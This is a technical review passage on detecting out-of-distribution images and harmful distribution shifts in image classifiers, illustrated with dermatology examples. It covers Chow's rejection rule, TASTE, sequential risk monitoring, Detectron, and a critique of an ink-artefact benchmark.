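The detectors can be compared directly on ordinary images because they all have the same false-alarm rate of 5%. Maximum probability caught the most mistakes on these images with all six classifiers, but it still missed more than half of them.

On ImageNet-R the false-alarm rates differ, so the ranking depends on how bad a rejection is compared with a wrong answer. Out of 1,000 images, maximum probability lets through about 218 wrong answers and rejects 471 images. Maximum logit, which uses the largest class score before the network converts the scores to probabilities, lets through only 32 but rejects 783. If a rejection is a fifth as bad as a wrong answer, the totals are 218 + 0.2 × 471 ≈ 312 for maximum probability and 32 + 0.2 × 783 ≈ 189 for maximum logit,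 so maximum logit does much better despite its lower F1. Maximum probability does better only when a rejection is more than about 0.6 times as bad as a wrong answer. A clinic could also raise its confidence threshold, which might reverse the result again.

### Changes that move the classifier's output

Maximum probability ignores where the training images lie, while a density model of those images ignores the classifier. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, combine the two in a score meant to respond only to changes that matter to the classifier. Let f(x) now stand for one of its numerical outputs, such as the probability of "malignant", and p for the density of the training images. The score is based on

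L_p f(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x).

The gradient ∇f shows how the output responds to a small change in each part of the input, and ∇log p points towards more typical inputs. Δf, the sum of the second derivatives of f, makes the average of L_p f exactly zero over the training distribution. If the test images come from a different density q, the average becomes

−E_q[∇f(x) · ∇log(q(x)/p(x))].

The shift therefore registers only to the extent that it moves inputs in a direction that changes the output. Suppose the inputs are border irregularity x₁ and brightness x₂, both with a standard normal distribution in training, and the output is 2x₁. Then L_p f(x) = −2x₁. Darkening every photograph by five units leaves the average of L_p f at zero, while raising irregularity by one unit changes it to −2. In Kozyra and Reinert's experiment on artificial data, the prediction error and the TASTE value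 likewise both peaked when the shift followed the predictor's sensitive direction, whereas a density-based score hardly varied with direction.

TASTE scores an image by computing L_p f for it and subtracting the average of L_p f over the training data. It rejects the image if the size of the result exceeds a threshold. It can also divide the score among the pixels, which could help a clinic see whether the ink or the mole caused a rejection. Since nobody knows p for photographs, TASTE needs a second model, such as a diffusion model, to estimate ∇log p, and the quality of that estimate affects the score.

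A change in the output isn't necessarily a mistake, though. In the example above, the score is largest for very irregular moles, which may be the easiest to diagnose. Like other scores that depend on the classifier's output, it would also miss a rare cancer that differs from benign moles only in brightness. Kozyra and Reinert report that TASTE closely tracks the loss of performance across their experiments, but its advantage over other detectors depends on the kind of shift.

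### Luck, new models and ordinary mistakes

Deciding by whether the model fails treats a lucky answer as a success. If a classifier answers "malignant" for 100 photographs of moles completely hidden by ink, and half of the moles are malignant, this rule puts 50 photographs in the accept group and 50 in the reject group, although nothing in the images distinguishes them. A detector that rejects all 100 is then scored as having made 50 false alarms. Under Chow's rule, with a loss of 0.2 per rejection and 1 per error, rejecting them all gives a total loss of 20 and answering gives 50, so rejection is the right decision even for the photographs the classifier labels correctly.

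The best reply is that luck can make a single label misleading but averages out over many images, so labeling images by whether the classifier fails can still identify the better detector. If the classifier has a 60% chance of being right about a certain kind of image, about 60% of such images will land in the accept group. The best possible detector then ranks images by the probability that the classifier is correct, and a threshold of 1 − c on that probability gives Chow's rule again. Labeling by failure still inflates the false-alarm rate on unreadable images, most of all when there are few classes and guesses are often right.

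Deciding by whether the model fails is unreliable when the classifier is right for a bad reason. A classifier that treats ink as a sign of malignancy may still be right about most marked moles, so under this rule the detector should accept them. More photographs from the same clinic won't expose the problem. Testing for it requires benign moles with just as much ink on them.

Another objection is that the labels depend on the model. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet50 misclassified with high confidence, so the ordinary ResNet50 gets 0.0% of them right and all of them belong in its reject group. ViT-B/16 gets 20.8% right, so a fifth of the same photographs belong in its accept group. Under this rule, no benchmark can have fixed accept and reject labels. A higher detection rate also doesn't necessarily mean a better system. On ordinary images, maximum probability detected 33.5%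 of the robust ResNet50's mistakes and 38.3% of the standard one's. But the robust network makes fewer mistakes, and 14.2% of its accepted answers are wrong, against 16.9% for the standard network.

Labels tied to the model are reasonable for someone deploying a system, because they want to know how that particular system behaves. Updating the labels also takes little work, since the true classes stay the same and only the classifier has to be run again. Two models can be compared by coverage and the error rate among their answers instead of by detection rates. On ImageNet-R, the ViT-B/16 system in the first table answers about 46% of images and gets 23% of those wrong, while the CLIP system answers 81% and gets 30% wrong. A clinic can choose between the two once it knows the consequences of rejecting an image.

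The third complaint is that the name does not fit, because an ordinary photograph of an ambiguous mole goes into the reject group if the classifier gets it wrong, although nothing about the photograph is out of distribution. Averly and Chao reply that the user also needs to intervene when the classifier gets an ordinary image wrong, and they report results for ordinary, shifted and new-class images separately. A detector that no longer has to accept these ordinary mistakes can also use a stricter threshold. With the standard ResNet50 and maximum probability, the share of wrongly accepted images in iNaturalist, a new-class collection of plants and animals, fell from 52.8% to 29.6%.

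Still, a test that records only whether the model was right or wrong omits the cause of a mistake, which affects what the clinic should do next. An ambiguous mole needs a second opinion or a biopsy, while a blurred photograph needs to be retaken, and a rise in blurred photographs may mean the camera needs repair.

### When the average error rises

Deciding whether to repair the camera or retrain the model requires many photographs rather than one. Let R be the model's risk, meaning its average loss on a distribution. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0, the risk is simply the error rate. A test for harmful shift starts from the null hypothesis

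R_target ≤ R_source + ε,

where the source is the distribution on which engineers validated the model, the target is the data it now receives, and ε is the tolerated increase. The test raises an alarm when the data contradict this hypothesis. With a source error of 10% and a tolerance of five points, a new camera that changes every image is harmless as long as the error stays at or below 15%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, built a test that can run continuously. It has three steps:

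1. Measure the error on labelled source data and add a margin for chance, which gives an upper bound on the source risk.
2. As labels for the new data arrive, keep updating a lower bound on the target risk.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus ε.

Suppose a clinic finds an error rate of 12.5% on 1,000 source photographs. In one simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the margin for a source sample of that size was about 2.5 points, which would put the upper bound on the clinic's source error rate at 15%. Adding a tolerance of five points puts the alarm threshold at 20%.

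The lower bound is the harder part because an ordinary confidence bound is valid for only one look at the data, and recalculating it after every photograph creates many chances to be misled. When Podkopaev and Ramdas monitored simulated data this way, the false-alarm rate of a standard bound soon exceeded its intended limit of 10%.

One of their solutions treats the evidence as winnings from a bet. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that the error rate is at most m. After each photograph, the money is multiplied by

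1 + λ(Z − m),

where Z is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the gambler chooses the stake λ before seeing the result. With m = 0.2 and λ = 1, each wrong answer multiplies the money by 1.8 and each right answer by 0.8. If the true error rate is exactly 20%, the average factor is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units to 1 in 20, however long the game lasts.

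If 15 of the first 50 answers at the new clinic are wrong, the gambler has 1.8¹⁵ × 0.8³⁵ ≈ 2.7 units, and monitoring continues. If 18 are wrong, the gambler has about 31 units, and the clinic can reject the claim that the error rate is 20% or less. If each of the two bounds has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the probability that the system ever raises a false alarm is at most 10%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the test, with a tolerance of ten points, on corrupted images of handwritten digits. Some corruptions did not harm the network, and only moving the digit consistently raised an alarm, although people would probably find that change the least troublesome. In a second experiment, they added fog at three strengths to CIFAR-10 photographs and monitored a model that returns a set of possible labels. Only the densest fog consistently reduced the share of sets containing the correct label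 by more than the five points allowed.

The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, including changes in p(y|x). It requires a bounded loss, independent examples and true labels for at least some of the new images. Those labels may arrive late, and in a clinic they may also be unrepresentative. If doctors biopsy only suspicious moles, the error is measured only on those moles and may miss a rise in overlooked melanomas.

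#### Drift and slow alarms

The betting bound assumes that the error rate stays constant after the shift. For gradual changes, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound, which tracks the average risk since monitoring began. This average changes slowly after a long period of low error. Suppose the error rate was 10% for 1,000 photographs and then jumped to 40%. The running average would pass a 15% limit only after another 200 photographs. After 10,000 photographs at 10%, it would take another 2,000, and the test would need still more data to establish the crossing with confidence.

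One remedy is to start a new test at every step and raise the alarm when any of them does. False alarms will then eventually happen, so one can only guarantee a bound on the average time until the first. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, apply another change-detection method to the same problem, and its expected delay is shorter when the increase in risk is larger.

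Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, try to use fewer true labels. They let a second model label the plentiful unlabelled images and use the few true labels to correct its bias. For example, suppose the second model's labels give the monitored classifier an error rate of 20% on the unlabelled images and 22% on the labelled ones. If the true labels give 30% on the labelled images, the corrected estimate is 20 + (30 − 22) = 28%. This estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, and an accurate second model makes it less noisy.

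In the image experiment, each time step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, with gradually increasing noise. The true running risk crossed the risk limit at step 600. The new method raised the alarm at about step 760 and the original method at about step 800, so the unlabelled images cut the delay by about a fifth. A method by Schirmer and colleagues (2025) that uses no true labels raised no alarm during the experiment. These tests allowed a 25% probability of a false alarm, and allowing a lower probability would mean longer delays.

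### Disagreement as a substitute for labels

Without true labels, one can still test whether the training data determine the answers. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) do this with Detectron, which tries to train classifiers that agree with the deployed one on familiar images and contradict it on new ones. If this is easy, the training data do little to determine the answers for the new images, and the deployed classifier may be unreliable on them.

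Suppose a clinic has 20 unlabelled photographs from a new camera. Detectron trains another classifier of the same type on the original labelled data, with an extra reward for disagreeing with the deployed classifier on the 20 photographs. Each disagreement earns 1/21 of the reward for classifying a training image correctly, so disagreeing on all 20 earns less than getting one more training image right. Detectron then removes the photographs on which the two classifiers disagree and repeats the process with the rest, training up to five new classifiers in all. The test statistic is the share of the 20 photographs on which at least one new classifier disagreed with the deployed one.

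To find the normal level of disagreement, Detectron repeats the procedure 100 times with 20 unseen photographs from the original source. It reports a shift if the classifiers disagree more on the new photographs than they did in 95% of these rounds. A second version uses the entropy of the classifiers' averaged probabilities, which measures how evenly those probabilities are spread over the labels. The table shows how often this version detected two real shifts, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer collection made to resemble CIFAR-10, and Camelyon17 contains images of tissue from several hospitals.

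| Data and number of new images | Detectron (entropy) | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, 10 images | 35% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10.1, 20 images | 56% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10.1, 50 images | 92% | 74% |
| Camelyon17, 10 images | 97% | 42% |
| Camelyon17, 20 images | 100% | 62% |
| Camelyon17, 50 images | 100% | 89% |

Ten unlabeled images from another hospital were nearly always enough for Detectron to detect the shift. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) builds on Detectron because, according to the paper, it performs best with fewer than 100 samples and needs little tuning.

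However, Detectron's experiments tested the null hypothesis that the source and target distributions are the same, whereas Podkopaev and Ramdas's null is that the error has risen by no more than ε. Ginsberg and colleagues prove that enough extra disagreement implies a covariate shift, but the deployed classifier may not be making more mistakes, since it may be right where the new classifiers disagree with it. All the shifts in their main experiments reduced performance, so the results don't show whether Detectron would also flag a harmless shift.

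Detectron also assumes that p(y|x) stays the same. Without labels, no method can detect that doctors have redefined "malignant" if the photographs look the same as before. If Detectron's classifiers are trained for too long, they disagree with the deployed one on every image, so their disagreement no longer distinguishes new images from familiar ones. Ginsberg and colleagues also warn that the test may miss harmful shifts when too many different models fit the training data equally well, and they advise users not to trust its output blindly.

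### Bad photographs behind a good average

Even a perfect test of average risk can't decide which photographs to reject. Suppose the lesion classifier has an error rate of 10%, the clinic tolerates 15%, and ink hides the mole in 5% of new photographs. If the classifier is wrong half the time on those and as accurate as before on the rest, the average error is

0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 50% = 12%.

The null hypothesis is true, so an alarm would count as a false one. Yet the system is guessing for one patient in twenty, and Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 0.2 would reject every one of those photographs. In general, if a share π of the photographs has a higher error rate R_bad and the rest stay at R_source, the shift counts as harmless as long as

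π(R_bad − R_source) ≤ ε.

With these figures, ink could hide the mole in one photograph out of eight before the average error exceeded the limit. An improvement elsewhere can also mask the damage. If a better camera cut the error on the clear photographs to 8%, the average error would be 10.1%, almost the same as before the ink appeared.

Rejecting every image after an alarm is the opposite mistake. If fog raises the error rate to 20%, the shift is harmful by the clinic's standard, but four out of five answers are still right. An alarm is a reason to investigate or retrain, and a detector that scores each image separately may still identify many that the system can safely answer.

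A clinic can use both kinds of rule by monitoring the error among the photographs that its detector accepts. It should also track the share of photographs rejected, because a detector that rejects more and more can keep the error low while the system becomes useless. The clinic could also run a separate test for each kind of photograph, such as those with ink touching the mole. Five tests, each with a 2% false-alarm probability, keep the overall false-alarm probability within 10%, but each test needs enough labelled photographs of its own, and somebody has to decide in advance which kinds to look for.

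## Deciding by a named artefact: ink and colour charts on skin images

Researchers can also name an artefact before testing and use it to decide which images are OOD. They remove every image with the artefact from the training data and count every test image with it as OOD, however severe the shift is and whether or not the classifier gets the image right. Anthony and colleagues do this with ink and with colour charts (coloured reference patches in the photograph). The rule is easy to apply because anyone can see whether a photograph has ink on it, but it is harder to show that a system should reject the photograph for that reason.

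### A training set without ink

Anthony and colleagues searched ISIC, a public collection of skin photographs, by hand for images with rulers, ink or colour charts. They trained networks on 25,266 photographs with none of these to label lesions as malignant or benign. Another 6,316 clean photographs made up the accept group. The reject groups came from 2,358 photographs with ink and 8,964 with colour charts.

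They call this setting "real covariate OOD", meaning that the artefacts occur naturally in images from the same source as the training data. In their "semantic OOD" setting, the test images come from classes absent from training. In "synthetic covariate OOD", software adds an artefact to a clean image. The synthetic images let the researchers change one property of an artefact at a time, and aren't meant to resemble what a clinic would receive.

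The same kind of mark can be a covariate shift in one task and a semantic shift in another. Ink on skin is a covariate shift here, but the main paper lists ink on metal nuts and pills as semantic. The nut classifier's classes are "no defect", "bent", "flipped" and "scratch", so ink is a kind of defect it has never seen. The supplement, however, calls the ink on these industrial parts a covariate artefact.

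Anthony and colleagues leave new hospitals and new scanners out of the real covariate setting because a simple check of an image's metadata, the stored record of where and how it was taken, already reveals them. A clinic has to find ink in the image itself. This is a good reason for testing detectors on ink, but it doesn't help determine which images the classifier can diagnose, because metadata can show that a scanner is new without showing whether the diagnoses are still reliable.

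### Red ink is easier to detect than black

The study compares 40 detectors, in 3,795 configurations, on seven benchmarks. Of the 30 post-hoc detectors, 13 are "confidence-based", meaning they use the classifier's output or its last layer of features, and 17 are "feature-based", meaning they use hidden layers. Anthony and colleagues trained each classifier 25 times with different random seeds and averaged the results. They also labelled the artefacts in 11,355 images by colour.

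Detectors usually caught an artefact more easily when its colour was closer to the lesion's, although one might expect the artefacts least like the training images to be the easiest to detect. The average lesion is a reddish brown, with red, green and blue values of (176, 116, 77), and most detectors caught red ink more easily than black, purple or green ink. The researchers call this the Invisible Gorilla Effect, after an experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

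The table shows AUROC for a ResNet18 classifier. FeatureNorm scores an image by the size of its features.

| Detector | Red ink | Other ink | Red, orange and yellow charts | Other charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 85.7% | 70.1% | 91.3% | 90.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 77.0% | 63.6% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| FeatureNorm | 75.1% | 52.9% | 62.4% | 58.1% |
| ViM | 75.3% | 74.5% | 65.2% | 64.0% |
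| Maximum probability | 69.8% | 68.7% | 57.5% | 55.4% |
| DICE | 69.0% | 71.3% | 59.1% | 57.0% |

The first three detectors are feature-based and the last three are confidence-based. Averaged over both artefacts, AUROC was 7.1 points lower for the dissimilar colours than for the similar ones with feature-based detectors, and 1.5 points lower with confidence-based ones. DICE, however, did slightly better on the dissimilar ink. Anthony and colleagues report no drop on any of the skin benchmarks for only one method, a diffusion model that scores images by how badly it reconstructs them. It took 4.8 seconds per image, compared with 12 milliseconds for the Mahalanobis score.

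The pattern also appeared with other networks. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC fell from 80.0% on red ink to 52.4% on the other colours with VGG16, an older convolutional network, and from 79.5% to 69.4% with a vision transformer.

### Changing the colour and changing the heart

Red charts might differ from blue ones in more than colour. For example, they could come from another clinic or sit in another part of the frame. To rule this out, Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts with software, keeping their texture. They turned red, orange and yellow charts black, and gave the others the average colour of a lesion. With the Mahalanobis score, AUROC fell from 96.7% to 93.8% for the charts turned black and rose from 95.4% to 96.1% for those given the lesion colour. Recolouring reversed the order of the two groups, which is good evidence that colour was the cause, although the differences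 are small.

A second control changes what the classifier learns to recognize, not the artefact. Anthony and colleagues trained networks to recognize an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright. They then added squares of varying brightness, covering 1% of the image, at random positions. The Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better than dark ones, with an average AUROC difference of 6.31%. When they darkened the heart in every X-ray and trained new networks on those images, the score detected dark squares better, by 4.28%.

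This is the most convincing experiment in the study, because darkening the hearts made dark squares easier to detect, and a simpler explanation predicts the opposite. Under that explanation, dark squares should have become less unusual and harder to detect, since darker hearts make dark patches more common in the training images.

### An explanation from the features

The proposed explanation starts from the low weight that the Mahalanobis score gives to directions in which the training features vary a lot. If the colour of an artefact moves an image's features by 5 units in a direction where the training features have a standard deviation of 1, it adds 5² = 25 to the squared distance. If the standard deviation is 10, it adds only (5/10)² = 0.25. A large change of colour can therefore have little effect on the score if it lies along a direction in which ordinary images already vary a lot.

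To check whether it does, Anthony and colleagues split the features into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training images vary along them. For each component k, they measured how well it separates artefacts of similar and dissimilar colours:

I_k = max(AUC_k, 1 − AUC_k).

AUC_k is the AUROC for telling the two colour groups apart by their position along that component. An I_k of 0.5 means the component carries no information about the artefact's colour, and an I_k of 1 means it separates the groups perfectly. On the ink images, the rank correlation between I_k and the component's variance was 0.47, so components more sensitive to colour tended to have higher variance.

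If those components cause the problem, removing them should help. The researchers took the five with the highest I_k, written as the columns of a matrix U, and projected them out of the features F:

F_⊥ = (I − UUᵀ)F.

They chose the components using colour charts and then tested the detectors on ink. Removing five components raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC from 63.6% to 75.8% on the dissimilar ink but hardly changed it on red ink (77.0% to 77.5%). FeatureNorm improved from 52.9% to 74.5% on the dissimilar ink, but XOOD-M got worse on both. Removing ten components cut the Mahalanobis score's AUROC to 53.7% on red ink and 59.4% on the dissimilar ink.

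The projection results support the explanation for some feature-based detectors. The explanation shows why an unusual colour adds little to the score, but it doesn't by itself show why red ink should score higher than green.

Varying the colours of the training images, a more familiar remedy, had mixed results. Mild variation raised the nearest-neighbour AUROC on dissimilar ink from 70.1% to 77.3% but lowered the maximum-probability AUROC on red ink from 69.8% to 63.5%. Strong variation also reduced the classifier's accuracy on clean images by 5.5 points.

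### Twenty-two photographs with red ink

The large effects come from a very small sample. Only 22 photographs have red ink alone and 22 have green ink alone, against 1,481 with purple and 839 with black. The chart test has 947 photographs with charts in the similar colours and 1,186 with charts in the dissimilar ones. The 7.1-point average drop for feature-based detectors combines a drop of about 12 points for ink with one of about 2 points for charts.

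Anthony and colleagues report narrow confidence intervals and a p-value of about 0.000003 for the difference between red and green ink under the Mahalanobis score. Both describe variation across the 25 trained networks, which were all tested on the same 22 red-inked photographs. They show that retraining wouldn't remove the difference, but not that another 22 photographs with red ink would give the same result. A standard approximation puts the sampling error of an AUROC of 77% from 22 images at about 12 points in either direction, nearly as large as the 13-point gap between the inks. The controls with charts and X-rays make the direction of the effect credible, but its size for ink remains uncertain.

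The chart test is larger but selective. It uses only single-colour charts that cover less than 10% of the image, which leaves 2,133 of the 8,964 photographs. Only five of these small charts are black. The test excludes larger charts because detectors find them almost perfectly whatever their colour, so the result applies to artefacts that are hard to detect, as the paper states.

The detectors' settings are another reason for caution. For each type of artefact, Anthony and colleagues chose the setting with the best average result on that artefact's test images. A clinic couldn't do this, because it doesn't know in advance which artefact will turn up. The comparison also favours feature-based detectors, because nearest neighbours had 330 settings to choose from with ResNet18, while maximum probability had one. The choice of setting affects the main finding too, since at some layers of the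 network the Mahalanobis score detected red ink no better than purple or black.

The industrial images add little support. The metal-nut test has eight photographs with blue ink and eight with black. Their average colours are almost equally far from that of the nut (40.9 and 45.1 units), and the researchers set the threshold between "similar" and "dissimilar" at 42, which makes blue the similar colour. The caption of the results table labels black as similar instead, so it is unclear which colour the detectors found more easily.

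### Does ink make the diagnosis impossible?

None of this shows that a system should reject photographs with ink on them. Anthony and colleagues defend labelling such photographs OOD in their supplement. They argue that some covariate shifts hide or distort the visual cues a diagnosis needs, and that a confident answer is then unjustified even if it is right. They accept that shifts range from harmless to severe enough to invalidate the task, and they define OOD operationally because, they argue, any absolute boundary would presuppose a perfect detector. As evidence that their own artefacts matter, they report that the classifier's accuracy fell by 20 points on photographs with purple ink and by 9 points on those with black ink.

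A fall in accuracy shows that the classifier did worse on these photographs, but there are at least three possible reasons:

- The ink covers part of the lesion, so the evidence is missing.
- The evidence is still visible, but a network that has never seen ink is confused by it.
- The marked lesions are different from the unmarked ones, and the network would do worse on them even without ink.

Only the first would make the task unanswerable. The third is easy to overlook. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 90% of benign lesions and 60% of malignant ones, and one clean photograph in ten shows a malignant lesion. Its accuracy on clean photographs is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%. If clinicians mark the lesions that worry them, and half of the marked ones are malignant, accuracy on marked photographs is 75%, which is 12 points lower even though the ink has had no effect.

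Missing evidence may not fully explain the loss. An opaque line hides the same part of a mole whether it is purple or black, yet the loss was more than twice as large for purple. Either the network reacts to the colour, which would be a failure of robustness, or clinicians use the two inks on different lesions or in different ways. The annotations record the ink's colour but not how much of the lesion it covers, so they aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

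Photographing the same mole with and without ink could separate them. If the classifier is right about the clean photograph and wrong about the marked one, the ink caused the mistake. If dermatologists can still diagnose the mole from the marked photograph, it still contains the evidence and the classifier wasn't robust enough to use it. Another test would be to train the classifier further, as in *LAION-C*, using the collection's more than two thousand photographs with ink.

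Anthony and colleagues point out that medical researchers often can't collect examples of every artefact a system will meet. Ink deliberately left out of training can stand in for an artefact that nobody foresaw, so the test measures whether a detector notices something new. This is the best defence of the study's design, and it holds even if ink is harmless in itself. It also means that "reject" in this test is a label for comparing detectors, not advice about what a clinic should do with an inked photograph. A clinic that knows about ink could train its classifier on inked photographs, which might solve the problem if the evidence needed for a diagnosis is still visible.

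The colour effect probably doesn't just reflect how well the classifier copes with each ink, because some detectors that don't use the classifier at all showed similar drops. This is better evidence than the correlation Anthony and colleagues cite, which was only 0.39 between the loss of accuracy and the Mahalanobis score's AUROC across the ink colours. That correlation compares averages for just four colours. With four points, two unrelated, normally distributed quantities would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 61% of the time, so the figure can't show whether the relationship is weak or strong.

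### Colour charts beside the lesion

The case for rejecting photographs with colour charts is weaker still. A chart can sit at the edge of the frame and leave the whole lesion visible, and the charts in the test cover less than a tenth of the image. According to the supplement, "these naturally occurring artefacts" substantially reduced accuracy, but the figure it cites is only for ink. Charts may well confuse a network trained without them, but the study gives no figure for their effect on accuracy.

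The study's best results came from the Mahalanobis score on colour charts, where it reached an AUROC of over 95% for either colour group, far above its results on ink. If the classifier can diagnose most of the lesions next to a chart, this detector would reject many photographs that the clinic could have used, and these would count as false alarms under the rule that accepts an image when the classifier is right. The classifier's accuracy on photographs with charts would show how many, and the researchers could calculate it from the classifiers and labels they already have.

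### Two precedents

To support their choice, Anthony and colleagues write that many earlier works treat covariate shifts as OOD, and cite two of them. The first, by Averly and Chao, supports the choice only in part, because its rule would put a photograph with ink and a correct diagnosis in the accept group. Anthony and colleagues explicitly want to detect some such images, because a correct answer can be a coincidence.

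The second, *OpenOOD v1.5*, takes nearly the opposite position. It formally defines OOD broadly, but its full-spectrum test treats shifted images of known classes as inputs to accept. *Generalized ODIN*, which aims to detect covariate shift, would have been a better precedent. The mistaken citation doesn't undermine the argument about missing evidence, but it makes the practice look more settled than it is.

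### Smoke, scanners and CT

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), another medical benchmark, uses a different boundary. Its 14 datasets cover three tasks: classifying cells in tissue images, identifying surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations, and recognizing Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. It sorts the shifted images into "covariate-shifted in-distribution", near-OOD and far-OOD.

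*OpenMIBOOD* places a new scanner, which Anthony and colleagues leave out, in its covariate-shifted in-distribution group, both for tissue images and for brain scans. It places surgical smoke there too. Like ink, smoke appears in the image, gets in front of the object and is unrelated to the object's class. Anthony and colleagues' definition of real covariate OOD would probably include smoke if the training frames had none. *OpenMIBOOD* counts even frames with heavy smoke as in-distribution, although heavy smoke could hide an instrument more completely than a small chart hides a mole.

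The brain scans show where the benchmark's boundary lies. The classifier learns from T1-weighted MRI scans. T2-weighted scans, another type of MRI, count as covariate-shifted in-distribution. CT scans of people from the same collection count as near-OOD, although the diagnoses still apply. Under a strict division by type of shift, both would be covariate, but Gutbrod and colleagues make an exception when the images differ so much that unreliable classification can reasonably be expected. They apply it to CT because CT shows the shrinkage of brain tissue less clearly than MRI but is more sensitive to calcium deposits, and both matter for the diagnosis.

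This exception comes closer than a rule that names ink to testing whether the evidence is still in the image. But it relies on an expectation about reliability, and another team could argue that a classifier trained on T1-weighted scans will also fail on T2-weighted ones. The metadata criterion divides the cases differently again. An MRI or CT file normally records the type of scan and the machine, so a simple check could catch the T2-weighted, CT and new-scanner images, and only the smoke would need a detector that analyses the image itself.

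In *OpenMIBOOD*, too, an in-distribution image isn't necessarily one to accept. Gutbrod and colleagues object to merging ordinary and covariate-shifted images into one accept group, as *OpenOOD v1.5* does in its full-spectrum test. They want researchers to test whether detectors can tell the two apart, because medical training data are often too scarce to make a classifier robust. A detector that flags every smoky frame would do well on their test and badly on a full-spectrum test with the same frames. They also cite a study by Cao and colleagues that groups images with unseen artefacts together with images of unseen diseases, so an inked mole would be near-OOD in that study. A photograph's category in one medical benchmark therefore can't be inferred from its category in another, even when both use the word "covariate".

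## Why no single definition holds for every application

*OpenMIBOOD* counts smoky surgical frames as in-distribution, while Anthony and colleagues count skin photographs with ink as OOD. Researchers have given several reasons why no single definition can settle such cases for every application, but not all of them support that conclusion. One argument does show that a definition has to mention the task as well as the images. Others show only that OOD inputs are hard to detect, which would be true even if everyone agreed on what they were.

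### One unfamiliar covariate

The simplest definition counts an input as OOD if it differs from the training data. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, a survey by Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), defines covariate shift in nearly this way. An image has shifted if "at least one covariate is different from that of any training sample". The covariates are the imaging view, image quality, the way a hospital acquires and processes its images, and the patient group. A child's chest X-ray is therefore shifted for a model trained on adults, and so is an X-ray with an implant if no training image had one.

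The definition covers far more than these sensible examples. Suppose that 30 independent covariates, such as sharpness, camera angle and the patient's age, describe each photograph, and that each covariate is divided into ranges. If a new photograph has a 2% chance, for each covariate, of falling into a range with no training photographs, the chance that at least one covariate is unfamiliar is 1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%. The definition would therefore flag almost half of the new photographs, even if they came from the same clinic and camera as the training data. With exact measurements instead of ranges, it would flag practically all of them, because an exact sharpness value almost never occurs twice.

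Hong and colleagues apply the definition less strictly. Their formal detector rejects an input that "deviates far" from the training samples, so someone has to decide how far an input may deviate. They also recommend varying the covariates in the training set to make the model robust, which is a reason to train on unfamiliar images instead of rejecting them.

Hong and colleagues do want a firm boundary for some images. Suppose a classifier is trained to tell two lung conditions apart on chest X-rays of normal contrast. A low-contrast X-ray and a chest CT could both show one of these conditions in an unfamiliar way. The classifier may still be able to read the X-ray, but its answer for the CT would be meaningless. Hong and colleagues put new types of scan and new parts of the body in a separate category, "contextual shift", which a system should reject without hesitation. Even this category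 depends on the model. For a model trained on both CT and MRI scans of several organs, an example they mention, a CT scan of one of those organs would not be a contextual shift.

The objection applies only to the unqualified definition. Setting a single tolerance for every application would resolve the objection if there were a neutral scale for stating that tolerance.

### Low density depends on the scale

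A detector could estimate the probability density of the training images and reject any image whose density is below a threshold. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that which images the detector rejects depends on how the images are represented, even if the density estimate is exact.

A single number is enough to show why. Let x be the stored brightness of a photograph, from 0 to 1, and let its density in the training data be p_X(x) = 1.5√x. Image files usually store brightness on a curved scale, so the amount of light that reached the sensor is roughly z = x². The two numbers carry the same information, since either can be calculated from the other. An interval of width dx around x becomes an interval of width dz = 2x dx around z, and both must contain the same probability:

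p_Z(z) dz = p_X(x) dx, so p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / (2x).

| | Dark photograph | Bright photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Stored brightness x | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Amount of light z | 0.026 | 0.656 |
| Density of x | 0.60 | 1.35 |
| Density of z | 1.88 | 0.83 |

With a threshold of 1, a detector that uses stored brightness rejects the dark photograph and a detector that uses the amount of light rejects the bright photograph, even though neither has made an estimation error.

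Any smooth, invertible change of scale f divides the density by |f′(x)|. In this example, the scale z = x^1.5 gives every photograph a density of 1, so none is less probable than another. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of scale can give images almost any densities. With two or more features, it can swap the densities of an ordinary image and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Training a network to produce features with a standard normal distribution therefore doesn't solve the problem. Typicality tests, which accept images whose log-density is close to the average, are just as sensitive to the choice of scale.

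A ratio of two densities, p(x)/q(x), doesn't depend on the scale used for x, because a change of scale divides both densities by the same amount. Here q is a background distribution that describes what anomalies look like, and somebody has to choose it. Using p alone is equivalent to choosing a uniform q. But a distribution that is uniform in stored brightness isn't uniform in the amount of light, so choosing a scale means making an unstated guess about the anomalies.

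"Improbable" isn't a complete definition of out-of-distribution input, but density detectors can still be useful. An engineer can choose a scale and a background distribution and state both. These choices depend on the application, because a clinic worried about ink needs a different background distribution from one worried about blur.

### Images the training source can't produce

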